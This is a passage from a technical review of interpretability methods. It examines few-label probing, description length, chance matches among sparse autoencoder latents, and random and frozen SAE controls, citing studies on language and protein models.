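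*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measures probe selectivity for 12 concepts at 19 points in the training of two language models, starting after the first step. Selectivity usually rose throughout training. Repeating a few-label test during training would similarly show when a concept becomes easy to find, which a single comparison with an untrained network cannot show.

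### Measuring how quickly a probe learns

Zhang and Bowman's result suggests measuring how quickly a probe improves with more labels, as well as how accurate it becomes. Voita and Titov combine both measures in one number, the description length of the labels.

In this thought experiment, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe can predict the labels from the activations, she can send far fewer bits. One version of this setup is called online coding.

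1. Alice sends the first block of labels without help from a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. If the probe gave the correct label a probability of p, that label costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits for p = 0.9.
4. They retrain their probes on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

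The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one.

Suppose there are 64 patches to label as "head" or "not head", in blocks of 8, 8, 16 and 32. The numbers below are invented.

| Block | Labels | Network A, bits per label | Network A, total | Network B, bits per label | Network B, total |
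|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.95 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.15 | 4.8 | 0.15 | 4.8 |
| All | 64 | | 22.4 | | 33.2 |

Both probes end up equally good, so a test at the end of training wouldn't distinguish the networks. Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 64 bits. With one, it takes 22.4 bits for network A and 33.2 for network B. The whole difference comes from the second and third blocks, when the probes had seen only 8 or 16 labels, which is the part of the learning curve that a few-label test measures.

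Voita and Titov applied the measure to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, in which probes learn either real parts of speech or arbitrary tags. On the first layer of ELMo, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for arbitrary ones, but the arbitrary tags took more than five times as many bits (515,000 against 96,000). On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on arbitrary tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but the arbitrary tags still took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for real ones.

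Voita and Titov also tried a version that penalizes the probe's weights directly and removes units the probe doesn't need, with similar results. A probe that began with two layers of 1,000 units kept 55 units in the first layer and 35 in the second for real tags, and 272 and 260 for arbitrary ones. They conclude that limiting the number of labels and limiting the size of the probe both measure the strength of the pattern that connects activations to labels.

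Description length also separates trained from random networks. Replacing ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones lowered part-of-speech accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the labels took about 50% more bits to encode. This control was milder than Zhang and Bowman's because it kept the trained word vectors.

These totals contain little information about the first two dozen labels. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, or about 950 words, so their probes made no predictions until they had more labels than any few-label test uses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses online coding with smaller steps, updating after every ten examples. But with so few labels, the total depends heavily on the order of the examples.

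### Separating old knowledge from new

A learning curve could still be steep because the task is easy to learn from scratch. To account for this, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) compared each curve in *oLMpics* with curves for altered versions of the task. They gave language models sentences with a blank and a choice of words to fill it. In one task, the sentence included two people's ages and the model had to choose between "younger" and "older".

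Before any training on the task, RoBERTa-Large was right 98% of the time and a version of BERT 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Talmor and colleagues then trained the part of each model that turns activations into words, using between 62 and 4,000 examples. Both models eventually reached 100%.

A control experiment tested how much of the task the models had learned from the examples. It removed every word except the two ages and replaced the answers with nonsense words, so a model could still learn the task from labels, but knowing English no longer helped. RoBERTa's accuracy, averaged over the learning curve, fell by 51 points. The version of BERT tested lost only 15, so it had probably learned much of the task from the examples.

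In another task, models had to choose how often something is true, such as whether chickens have horns, from five answers ranging from "never" to "always". No model did much better than guessing before training, and the best reached 57% afterward. A simple network with no language training beyond its word vectors reached 56%. Removing most of the words lowered the models' scores by 3 to 8 points. The models seem to have learned nearly everything they could do on this task from the labels.

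RoBERTa reached 98% accuracy without any training on the task, so its success did not come from a readout fitted to labels. But that accuracy is not enough to show that the model had a general concept of comparing ages. When Talmor and colleagues gave it sentences about years of birth and filled in numbers that looked like ages, its accuracy was 12%. It seemed to compare the numbers as ages and ignore what the sentence said about them. Even with no labels, success on a task can come from something narrower than the concept researchers have in mind.

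### Fast learning can favour a crude substitute

Few-label tests may even favour such substitutes over better representations. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an artificial example with two representations. One is the correct answer with occasional random errors, and the other is the raw data, which determines the answer exactly but through a complicated rule. If the errors affect one answer in ten, the noisy representation allows 90% accuracy after very few labels and never improves. The raw data is useless with few labels but allows a perfect score with enough of them.

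Similarly, a latent in the animal network for outlines against the sky might agree with "head" on 90% of patches, while the network's exact information about heads is spread over many latents. With three labels, the outline latent would predict heads better than a classifier trained on those many latents.

Whitney and colleagues found reversals of this kind in real data. They compared three representations of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, the activations of a network trained on small photographs, and a compressed code from a network trained to reconstruct the digits. With 60 labelled digits, the compressed code had the lowest average prediction error (loss), at 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the photograph network and 1.54 for the pixels. With 31,936, it had the highest loss, at 0.13, compared with 0.05 and 0.10 for the other two.

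Description length had the same problem, because its ranking changed with the number of labels. For predicting parts of speech, it ranked ELMo's word vectors best with 461 labelled examples and ELMo's first layer best with 474,838.

The result with few labels can be the right one to use if the claim is that the network represents a concept clearly, because a readout should then find the concept from few labels. But it is a mistake to rank representations before any of them has solved the task. To avoid this, Whitney and colleagues set a target loss ε in advance and report how many labels a probe needs to reach it. At a target of 0.1, the probe needed 3,395 labelled digits with the photograph network, all 31,936 with the pixels, and more than were available with the compressed code. With only 60 labels, the result for all three is "more than 60", which is much less misleading than a ranking.

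They also propose a version of description length that counts only the cost above the target:

surplus = Σₙ max(0, Lₙ − ε)

where Lₙ is the expected loss after n labels. If the target in the 64-label example is 0.15 bits, the surplus is 12.8 bits for network A and 23.6 for network B. A further 64 labels at 0.15 bits each would add 9.6 bits to both description lengths but nothing to either surplus, so the comparison no longer depends on how much data there happens to be.

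A few-label test could use the same approach. A researcher could set a target AUROC of 0.9 and report how many labeled photographs the trained network and an untrained one each need to reach it. This is more informative than a single score at three labels, but it doesn't show whether the readout got there by finding heads or outlines.

### When the labels also choose the feature

In all these comparisons, researchers fix the probe's input activations in advance. A few-label test on an SAE often also uses the labels to choose a latent. Having few labels is then a weakness, because with thousands of latents to choose from, some will fit the labels by luck.

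Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, each active on a random half of all patches, and none of them has anything to do with heads. A researcher labels eight patches and looks for a latent that is active on every head and nowhere else. Any one latent has a 1 in 2⁸ chance of matching all eight labels, so the expected number of perfect matches is

16,384 / 2⁸ = 64

If the SAE also contains a real head latent, the labels can't distinguish it from the roughly 64 meaningless latents that match by chance. Each extra label halves the expected number of chance matches, which falls to about one with 14 labels and about 0.001 with 24. A perfect match on 24 labels is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, even after searching the whole dictionary.

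Chance could easily produce an imperfect match. Of the 16.8 million possible patterns of right and wrong answers on 24 labels, 2,325 contain at most three errors, so about 2.3 of 16,384 random latents would get at least 21 labels right. The chance of finding at least one is 90%, so the best latent would probably look at least 87.5% accurate even if the SAE had learned nothing about heads.

Unlike these, most real latents are active on only a small fraction of inputs, which makes chance matches much rarer. If each latent were active on 1% of patches, and four of the eight labelled patches were heads, the expected number of perfect matches would fall from 64 to about 0.0002. But choosing a separate threshold for each latent makes chance matches more likely. Real latents are also not independent of the labels, since one for eyes or outlines may match for reasons other than chance.

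Because of this search, the labels used to select a latent can't also measure how good it is. All 65 tied latents score 100% on those eight labels, so only accuracy on new patches, where a meaningless latent will average 50%, is evidence about whether the researcher picked the right one.

With only 24 labels, it is better to use 16 to choose a latent and eight to score it than the reverse. Choosing with eight would usually select a meaningless latent, and the test would fail even if the SAE had a good head latent. With 16, the expected number of chance matches is 0.25, and a meaningless latent that got through would have only a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight remaining labels. But eight labels give only a very rough estimate of a latent's accuracy.

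Cross-validation uses the labels more efficiently. The researcher divides them in several different ways, selects a latent from scratch each time, and averages the scores on the labels left out. If the researcher instead selected the latent once from all 24 labels and cross-validated only the final readout, the latent would again be scored on labels used to select it. Different divisions may lead to different latents, in which case the average measures the selection procedure rather than any particular latent.

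The easier solution is to collect many more labels for scoring. The argument from scarcity requires only that few labels be used to choose or fit a readout, so researchers can score the finished readout on thousands of others.

### How many examples the score needs

A small scoring set makes results unreliable even when nobody has used it to choose anything. If a readout's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n independent examples is

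√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a readout that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 8 points with 24 examples and 1.2 points with 1,024. The 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side, so with 24 examples the measured accuracy could easily be anywhere from 64% to 96%. Labelling all 4,704 patches in the 24 photographs adds less information than labelling 4,704 independent examples would, because patches from one photograph show the same animal in the same light. The effective number of examples may be closer to 24 than to 4,704.

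When comparing two readouts, we also need to know how likely the test is to detect a real difference. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test, and usually want at least 0.8. *On the data requirements of probing* estimates power by repeatedly drawing smaller test sets and counting how often the difference is statistically significant. A test set of 256 examples was enough to compare BERT with a version damaged by brief training on scrambled text, because the two differed by about 13 points at detecting swapped words. BERT and a set of fixed word vectors differed by only about 3 points at telling past tense from present, so 1,024 examples were too few to compare them, though 4,096 were enough.

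A difference of 20 points, like the one between trained and untrained networks with 1% of the labels, is therefore fairly easy to detect, but a few dozen test examples can't establish a difference of 3 points between two kinds of feature.

Testing on more examples makes the score for one set of labeled photographs more precise, but it doesn't show how much the score depends on which few photographs the researcher happened to label. Imagine that a head-finder is right 90% of the time if its three labeled photographs include both a front view and a side view, and 50% of the time if they don't. If the views are equally common, a random set of three has a 1 in 4 chance of containing only one view. The average accuracy over many sets is then 80%, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

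The remedy is to repeat the test with different sets and report the spread. This takes more labels than a single test, since 20 separate sets of three require 60 labeled photographs. Fitted directions can vary even more than scores, as Scherbakov and colleagues found with their eight-story vectors.

In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained probes to detect whether sentences from company reports and news articles dealt with environmental issues, social issues or corporate governance. They plotted a label-efficiency curve, which shows accuracy against the number of training labels, for each of the twelve combinations of four language models and three topics. Each point below the full 1,000 labels is an average over five random draws.

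With 100 labels, the probes matched or beat the models' own yes-or-no answers in eight of the twelve cases, and with 250 labels they did so in eleven. They also matched a more complicated method of extracting concept vectors that was trained on all 1,000 labels, in seven cases with 100 labels and nine with 250. In three of those seven, the margin was no larger than one standard deviation across the draws, so a single draw could easily have given a different result.

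Even this spread is probably too small at the larger sizes. All the draws came from the same 1,000 sentences, so any two sets of 500 shared about half their sentences.

The curves start at 100 labels, well above the range of a few-label test, and the true number was higher. Hazenoot and colleagues had chosen the wording of the prompts around each sentence by comparing accuracy on all 2,000 labelled sentences for the topic, and had used 500 validation sentences to decide how to combine the activations of different words. Talmor and colleagues' test without training also relied on labels, because they tried several phrasings of each task and kept the one with the highest average accuracy across the models. Choices like these may add little to a score, but they use information from labels that a count of the final probe's training examples leaves out.

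## Whether extracted features beat raw activations and random features

If an SAE has found the network's concepts, a readout from its latents should need fewer labels than a probe on the raw activations. When one latent already separates "head" from everything else, the readout only has to find that latent and set a threshold on it, while the probe must learn a direction from the same few examples. The readout should also need fewer labels than one from features with random directions. Otherwise, the test detects no benefit from training the SAE.

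How large the saving should be depends on the activations. Suppose the average activations of two classes are a distance δ apart, and individual activations scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d directions. A simple probe takes the difference between the averages of n labelled examples from each class. The cosine between this estimate and the true direction is about

δ / √(δ² + 2d/n)

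With δ = 4 and n = 12, a readout using the true direction would be right 98% of the time. If the scatter is spread across all 3,584 dimensions of an activation in Gemma 2 9B, the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.16 with the true one, and the probe is right only 63% of the time. If the scatter is confined to 50 dimensions, the cosine is 0.81 and the accuracy is 95%. A perfect dictionary would therefore help a lot in the first case but very little in the second.

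### The study of 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE latents with raw activations on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the layer-20 activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word). They trained probes with 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples, and tested them on an average of 1,945 new examples per task.

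The SAEs had roughly 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. For each task, the researchers ranked the latents by how differently they behaved on the two classes:

difference for latent j = |average zⱼ over positives − average zⱼ over negatives|

where zⱼ is the latent's level of activity. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression to them. Five rival methods worked on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on the directions of greatest variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

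Reporting only the best test score from many SAE probes will make SAEs look good by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a comparison they call the "quiver of arrows".

1. Tune every method in the quiver by cross-validation on the training examples.
2. Pick the method with the best validation score.
3. Record that method's AUROC on the test examples.
4. Add the SAE probes to the quiver, repeat the procedure, and compare the two test scores.

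Adding SAE probes didn't raise the average test score at any number of training examples, even though the selection procedure picked them for up to 40 of the datasets. With the full training sets, it picked them for 14 datasets and the average fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help when one class was rare or when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. Google DeepMind's harmful-intent study found the same weakness.

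This comparison is least informative when labels are scarcest. Two or three training examples are too few to hold any out for validation, so the procedure picks whichever method does best on the training examples. A linear probe in thousands of dimensions will fit those perfectly, which makes the choice close to arbitrary. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that a larger set of candidate methods gives SAE probes more chances to win validation by overfitting. But when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best ordinary method, the SAE probe still did worse on average.

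The method for choosing latents may have been a bigger handicap. With two dozen labels and a million latents, some irrelevant latents will match the labels by chance. The method also ranks latents by raw differences in activity, so it favours those that reach high values over weaker ones that track the concept more consistently. The dictionary may have contained the right latent even though this method failed to select it. That would leave some support for the claim that the SAE had found the concept, but not for the claim that SAEs reduce the number of labels needed.

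Some failures came from the latents. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent was active on the English phrase but not on the French one. The latent detected its concept well, but that concept was narrower than its name suggested.

In a collection of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or not, one latent that was active on ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels and often seemed to be right. Three language models then voted on 1,000 of the sentences and rejected a quarter of the labels. On the sentences whose labels they rejected, the latent beat a probe on 128 latents, which clearly beat logistic regression on the raw activations. The single latent's advantage is real, but it comes as much from the simplicity of the readout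 as from what the latent represents, because a threshold on one latent has little room to fit mistaken labels. All three methods did about equally well on the full set of corrected labels.

A weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text slightly outperformed ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that pooled over the text beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes restricted to the last token. The pooled probes' win rate fell to 8.7% when the baseline also included an ordinary probe that could use the whole text, so over half of their apparent wins came from having access to text that the last-token baseline didn't use.

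SAE latents do beat raw activations in sparse probing, where the readout may use only one or a few features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that latents outscored single neurons, principal components and individual activation channels on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs. This is compatible with the negative result because an SAE gathers more of a concept into one latent than the network gathers into one unit, but a probe that can combine all the units can read the concept even when it is spread across them. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the network's true features might give only a mild advantage over ordinary linear probing. The calculation with 50 dimensions would also lead us to expect this.

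### Proteins with 8 to 384 labelled sequences

The best evidence that SAEs can reduce the number of labels needed comes from biology, where each label may require a laboratory experiment. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) used ESM2, a network trained on protein sequences much as language models are trained on text. For each protein they studied, they adapted a copy of ESM2 to the protein's evolutionary relatives, then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the copy's layer-24 activations.

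The labels measured how well mutated versions of a protein worked, such as how brightly a variant of green fluorescent protein glowed. Tsui and colleagues used 8, 24, 96 or 384 labels, the sizes of standard laboratory plates. They averaged each latent over the whole sequence and fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on the squared weights. They did the same with the layer-24 activations, known as the embedding, and with the logits, the scores the network outputs for each possible amino acid. They scored each regression by the rank correlation between predicted and measured function, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

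SAE features performed better in 58% of tasks across six datasets, five ways of splitting sequences into training and test sets, and the four training sizes. The table shows the published scores for random splits, averaged over the six datasets.

| Labelled sequences | SAE | Embedding | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 96 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 384 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

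The average gains over the embedding are small compared with the variation between runs. On individual datasets, the standard deviation of the SAE's score over nine runs was 0.15 to 0.19 with 8 sequences and 0.05 to 0.14 with 24. Many of the SAE's wins were also narrow, which a count of wins doesn't show. Tsui and colleagues count the SAE as ahead in 16 of 24 random-split comparisons (67%), but three of those 16 are ties to two decimal places. With 8 or 24 sequences, the SAE was clearly above both alternatives in only 6 of 12 comparisons.

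The SAE improved most on the embedding for green fluorescent protein, which accounts for more than half of the average gain at 24 sequences. On that protein, the SAE scored 0.38 (±0.12) and the embedding 0.26 (±0.10), but the plain logits scored higher than both, at 0.43 (±0.03), and varied far less. Without that protein, the averages at 24 sequences would be 0.42 for the SAE and 0.41 for the embedding.

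Tsui and colleagues suggest that the latents capture "more biologically meaningful patterns". To see what else could produce the gain, it helps to write out what ridge regression does. Leaving out the constant term, its prediction for a new sequence with features z is

y = Σᵢ αᵢ (zᵢ · z)

where zᵢ are the features of the labelled sequences. The labels and the penalty together fix 24 numbers, the αᵢ, and everything else depends on how similar the features make each pair of sequences. An SAE helps if it makes proteins that work equally well look more alike. It might do this by isolating biological motifs. It might also do it by discarding small variations that act as noise, or by rescaling the activations so that the penalty falls on different directions.

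Averaging over the sequence may give the SAE a further advantage. If a unit's activation is +1 at one position in a protein and −1 at another, the two cancel, giving the same average as a protein where the unit stays at 0. An SAE sets low values to zero before averaging, so the positive and negative parts can go to different latents and not cancel. A random dictionary with the same cut-off would also keep them apart. The study's main comparisons don't include one, so they can't show whether any advantage comes from biological meaning or from compression and regularisation.

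The same study used the latents to design proteins by raising those with the largest readout weights and decoding the result. This produced the best design for five of the six datasets, but the competing designs came from a different search procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features. On the only dataset with a laboratory measurement for every possible design, the SAE's best design scored 3.89, compared with 1.69 for the embedding and the logits and 3.61 for random mutation. The SAE's designs averaged 0.67, compared with 0.33 for the random ones.

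### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built random controls for language models by training three restricted kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) alongside ordinary ones. An SAE's encoder directions determine when each latent is active, and its decoder directions determine what an active latent adds to the reconstruction.

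- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions start at random and never change.
- Soft-frozen decoder: they may move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions start at random and never change, while the thresholds and the decoder still learn.

If high scores show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, the restricted SAEs should score much lower. In the main comparison, the best restricted SAE scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE, and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72. Sparse probing here uses a single latent to classify texts by profession, sentiment, language and similar properties. Causal editing changes one fact in the model's answers, for example moving Paris to Japan, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

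The full results for this setting, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, are less even. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| SAE | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The headline scores come from different restricted SAEs. The one with a frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on probing but not on editing, while the soft-frozen one nearly matched it on editing but not on probing. The gaps also look larger as error rates. With five latents, the trained SAE had an error rate of 15.1%, compared with 20.3% for the best restricted SAE. At layer 19, the rates were 10.0% and 17.1%.

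Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs were equal, because three runs can miss a sizeable difference. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much these scores change when researchers rerun the same test on the same SAE. For single-latent probing on SAEBench's five standard datasets, scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different. The headline gap was 0.03, so a real difference of that size would be hard to detect without repeated runs.

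Korznikov and colleagues think chance matches in a large dictionary inflate the probing scores. This is plausible, so a good single-latent score is weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept.

### What a frozen SAE can still learn

A few-label readout uses the latents' activity, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder SAE still learns its encoder, so it is a poor control for unlearned features. The frozen-encoder SAE is a fairer control for a few-label test. Its single-latent score was 0.638, compared with 0.721 for the trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing. Random encoder directions therefore achieved 62% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing at this layer. The figure was 73% at layer 19 and 80% in Llama-3-8B. The remaining 20% to 38% of the improvement depended on learning the directions.

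The soft-frozen decoder can learn more than its name suggests. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and u a real feature at right angles to it. The direction

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with r, so the rule permits it. It also has a cosine of 0.6 with the real feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a soft-frozen dictionary being able to represent an arbitrary feature direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is right, but a latent with a cosine of 0.6 has still learned a good deal about the feature.

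Korznikov and colleagues' own tests of stricter limits suggest that small changes to the decoder directions matter. With the directions frozen, the editing score was 0.562. Letting them move while keeping a cosine of at least 0.95 with their random starting directions raised it to 0.681, which closes three quarters of the gap to the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude instead that SAEs can score well while staying close to their random starting point. Both readings fit the results, since a direction can be mostly random while its usefulness comes from the part that training changed.

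The survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adds that causal editing was informative only at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the other two settings, trained and restricted SAEs all scored close to 0.5. The survey also cites a harder test by Makelov and colleagues, which used sentences like the one about Mary and John and required reproducing the effect of patching in an activation from a different sentence by editing only a few latents. An SAE with a frozen decoder did much worse than trained ones. The nearest thing to a published rebuttal of the wider pessimism is *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, though for steering rather than few-label probing.

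### Features that researchers planted

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from known features, to count how many an SAE recovered. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and added about 20 of them to form each activation. They then trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

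When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which allows exactly 20 active latents on every input, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of which were among the most common.

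An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well from the wrong features. TopK's near-perfect result in the first version shows that the right features were recoverable, so the other designs failed because of how they learn. But TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions performed nearly as well as the trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations between features would only make recovery harder. But their artificial data are harder than real data in another respect, because the active features interfere more with each other. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.1, so 19 other active features add interference of about √19 × 0.1, or 0.44 times one feature's strength. In 2,304 dimensions with 160 active features, the same calculation gives 0.26. This comparison is rough because real features are not random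 directions, but the low recovery rates may not carry over to language models.

### SAEs on networks that never learned anything

A frozen SAE still takes its input from a trained network's activations. If it passes a few-label test, the SAE's training may be unnecessary, but the network may still represent the concept. Testing the network's contribution requires an ordinary SAE on an untrained network.

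In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of them. Some versions kept the trained word vectors, and others were fully randomised. To score each latent, they had a language model describe what the latent responds to. A language model then received passages with some words marked and judged from the description whether the latent was active on those words.

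In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A control that gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared scored close to chance. This suggests that the random networks did so well because they still start from the same vector each time a word appears, and enough of that vector survives for an SAE to find a latent for a word like "river".

The latents were different in kind, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

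H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks it stayed low. The descriptions were equally accurate, but those for the random networks mostly described individual words.

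An SAE on an untrained network could therefore pass a few-label test that can be answered from one word, like the test for "living room". It should do much worse when the answer depends on context. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks similarly preserved the identity of nearby words but did not represent grammar in a form that was easy to learn. Heap and colleagues did not run few-label tests, so this remains a prediction for SAEs. The similarity they found also does not hold for every model, since the random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably lower and earlier work on one-layer networks had found a clear gap.

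### Whether the tests can tell good dictionaries from bad ones

If the tasks are too easy, good and bad dictionaries will score alike. Chanin tested this with 35 SAEs of varying quality on artificial data with known features. SAEs that had recovered the true features better tended to score higher on sparse probing, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 for features the SAEs had room to learn. But when the task was to detect a single feature with 16 latents, nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate, even though their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

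The collection of 113 tasks is the most reliable test Chanin examined, but it still distinguishes poorly between dictionaries. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) used it to compare several dictionary-learning methods on a small Pythia model. Across all methods and dictionary sizes, the average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73 with one feature and between 0.74 and 0.80 with five.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of text. Single-latent probing scores hardly changed between 5 million and 500 million tokens, but the features changed a great deal. In one SAE design, only 2% of the latents from the 5-million-token SAE closely matched a latent in the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29% of those from the 50-million-token SAE. Two dictionaries can therefore share few features and do equally well on the tasks, so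 the score cannot show which one, if either, contains the model's own concepts.

Training a dictionary may be unnecessary. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) takes one directly from the matrix that a language model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words. On four datasets, this dictionary kept 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's improvement over guessing. That makes it harder to credit the SAE's training for the success, but no harder to credit the language model's own training, which produced the matrix.

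Trained SAEs do much better than random dictionaries on some other tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tested finding the matching item in collections that included formal mathematics, program code and biomedical terms. The control was a random dictionary with the same number of features and the same average number active. The researchers decided in advance what result would count against their claim. The trained SAE did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons. On formal mathematics, it led by 0.10 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 means the correct match always comes first. The control was somewhat weaker than its size suggests, because 11% of its features were never active in the sample the researchers used to set its threshold.

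Results in medicine are mixed. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) studied a network that models the course of patients' diseases. Simple rules could recover features made by thresholding the network's raw units better than they could recover the SAE's latents, with a median score of 0.751 against 0.699. But the thresholded features left 81% of the variance in the activations unexplained, while the SAE left 0.2%. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which studied the prediction of clinical trial results, suggests one way random features can look better than they are. Neurons and random directions are active on almost any text, so they seem to respond to passages that fit their names. On passages written for a different feature's name, they still scored 36% to 66%, while SAE latents scored 2% to 4%. A few-label test should include the same check, by scoring a classifier trained to find heads on tails and feet.

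In many language models, a few units reach enormous values, which also affects comparisons of this kind. One direction can then carry up to 99.9% of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs reconstruct this direction from a different set of latents in every training run. In GPT-2, they ranked latents by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a separate run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Removing the dominant direction before training largely solved the problem.

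The dominant direction also distorts the variance an SAE appears to explain. If it carries a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost exactly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

Delisle and Tan put w at 0.78 for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the model used in the frozen-SAE table. In that table, the trained SAE explained 85.2% of the variance and the soft-frozen one 78.5%. If w was the same in those activations, the trained SAE explained about 32% of the remaining 22% of the variance and the soft-frozen one about 2%, so the gap between them is wider than it looks from the totals. This is a guess because the two studies used different text, but anyone with the SAEs could check it.

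Random latents can also serve as the control for an intervention. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* describes an SAE on a small network that forecasts how much the price of a stock-market fund will vary. Probes on the SAE's latents recovered four properties of the market, with R² between 0.27 and 0.49 on new data. The researchers then compared the effects of patching individual latents with those of patching random ones. Latents for the options' strike prices relative to the fund's price had 4.49 times the effect of random latents, but latents for the four properties that the probes had recovered had no more effect than random ones.

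## How the labels can supply the answer

Random dictionaries and untrained networks control for what the features contribute to a readout's success, but not for what the labelled examples contribute. A readout can succeed by detecting a nuisance, which is a property that differs from the target concept but occurs with it in the labelled data. For example, if the labelled heads happen to be against the sky, a readout for heads can succeed by detecting sky.

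Scarce labels make this problem worse because they rule out fewer substitutes for the target, even though they may also be too few to teach a readout what a head is. Suppose a nuisance agrees with the target on 90% of inputs. The chance of seeing no disagreement is 53% (0.9⁶) with six labelled examples and still 8% with 24. Without a disagreement, the labels fit the nuisance as well as the target, and a readout that detects only the nuisance will still be 90% accurate on new examples.

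### A perfect score from a mixed signal

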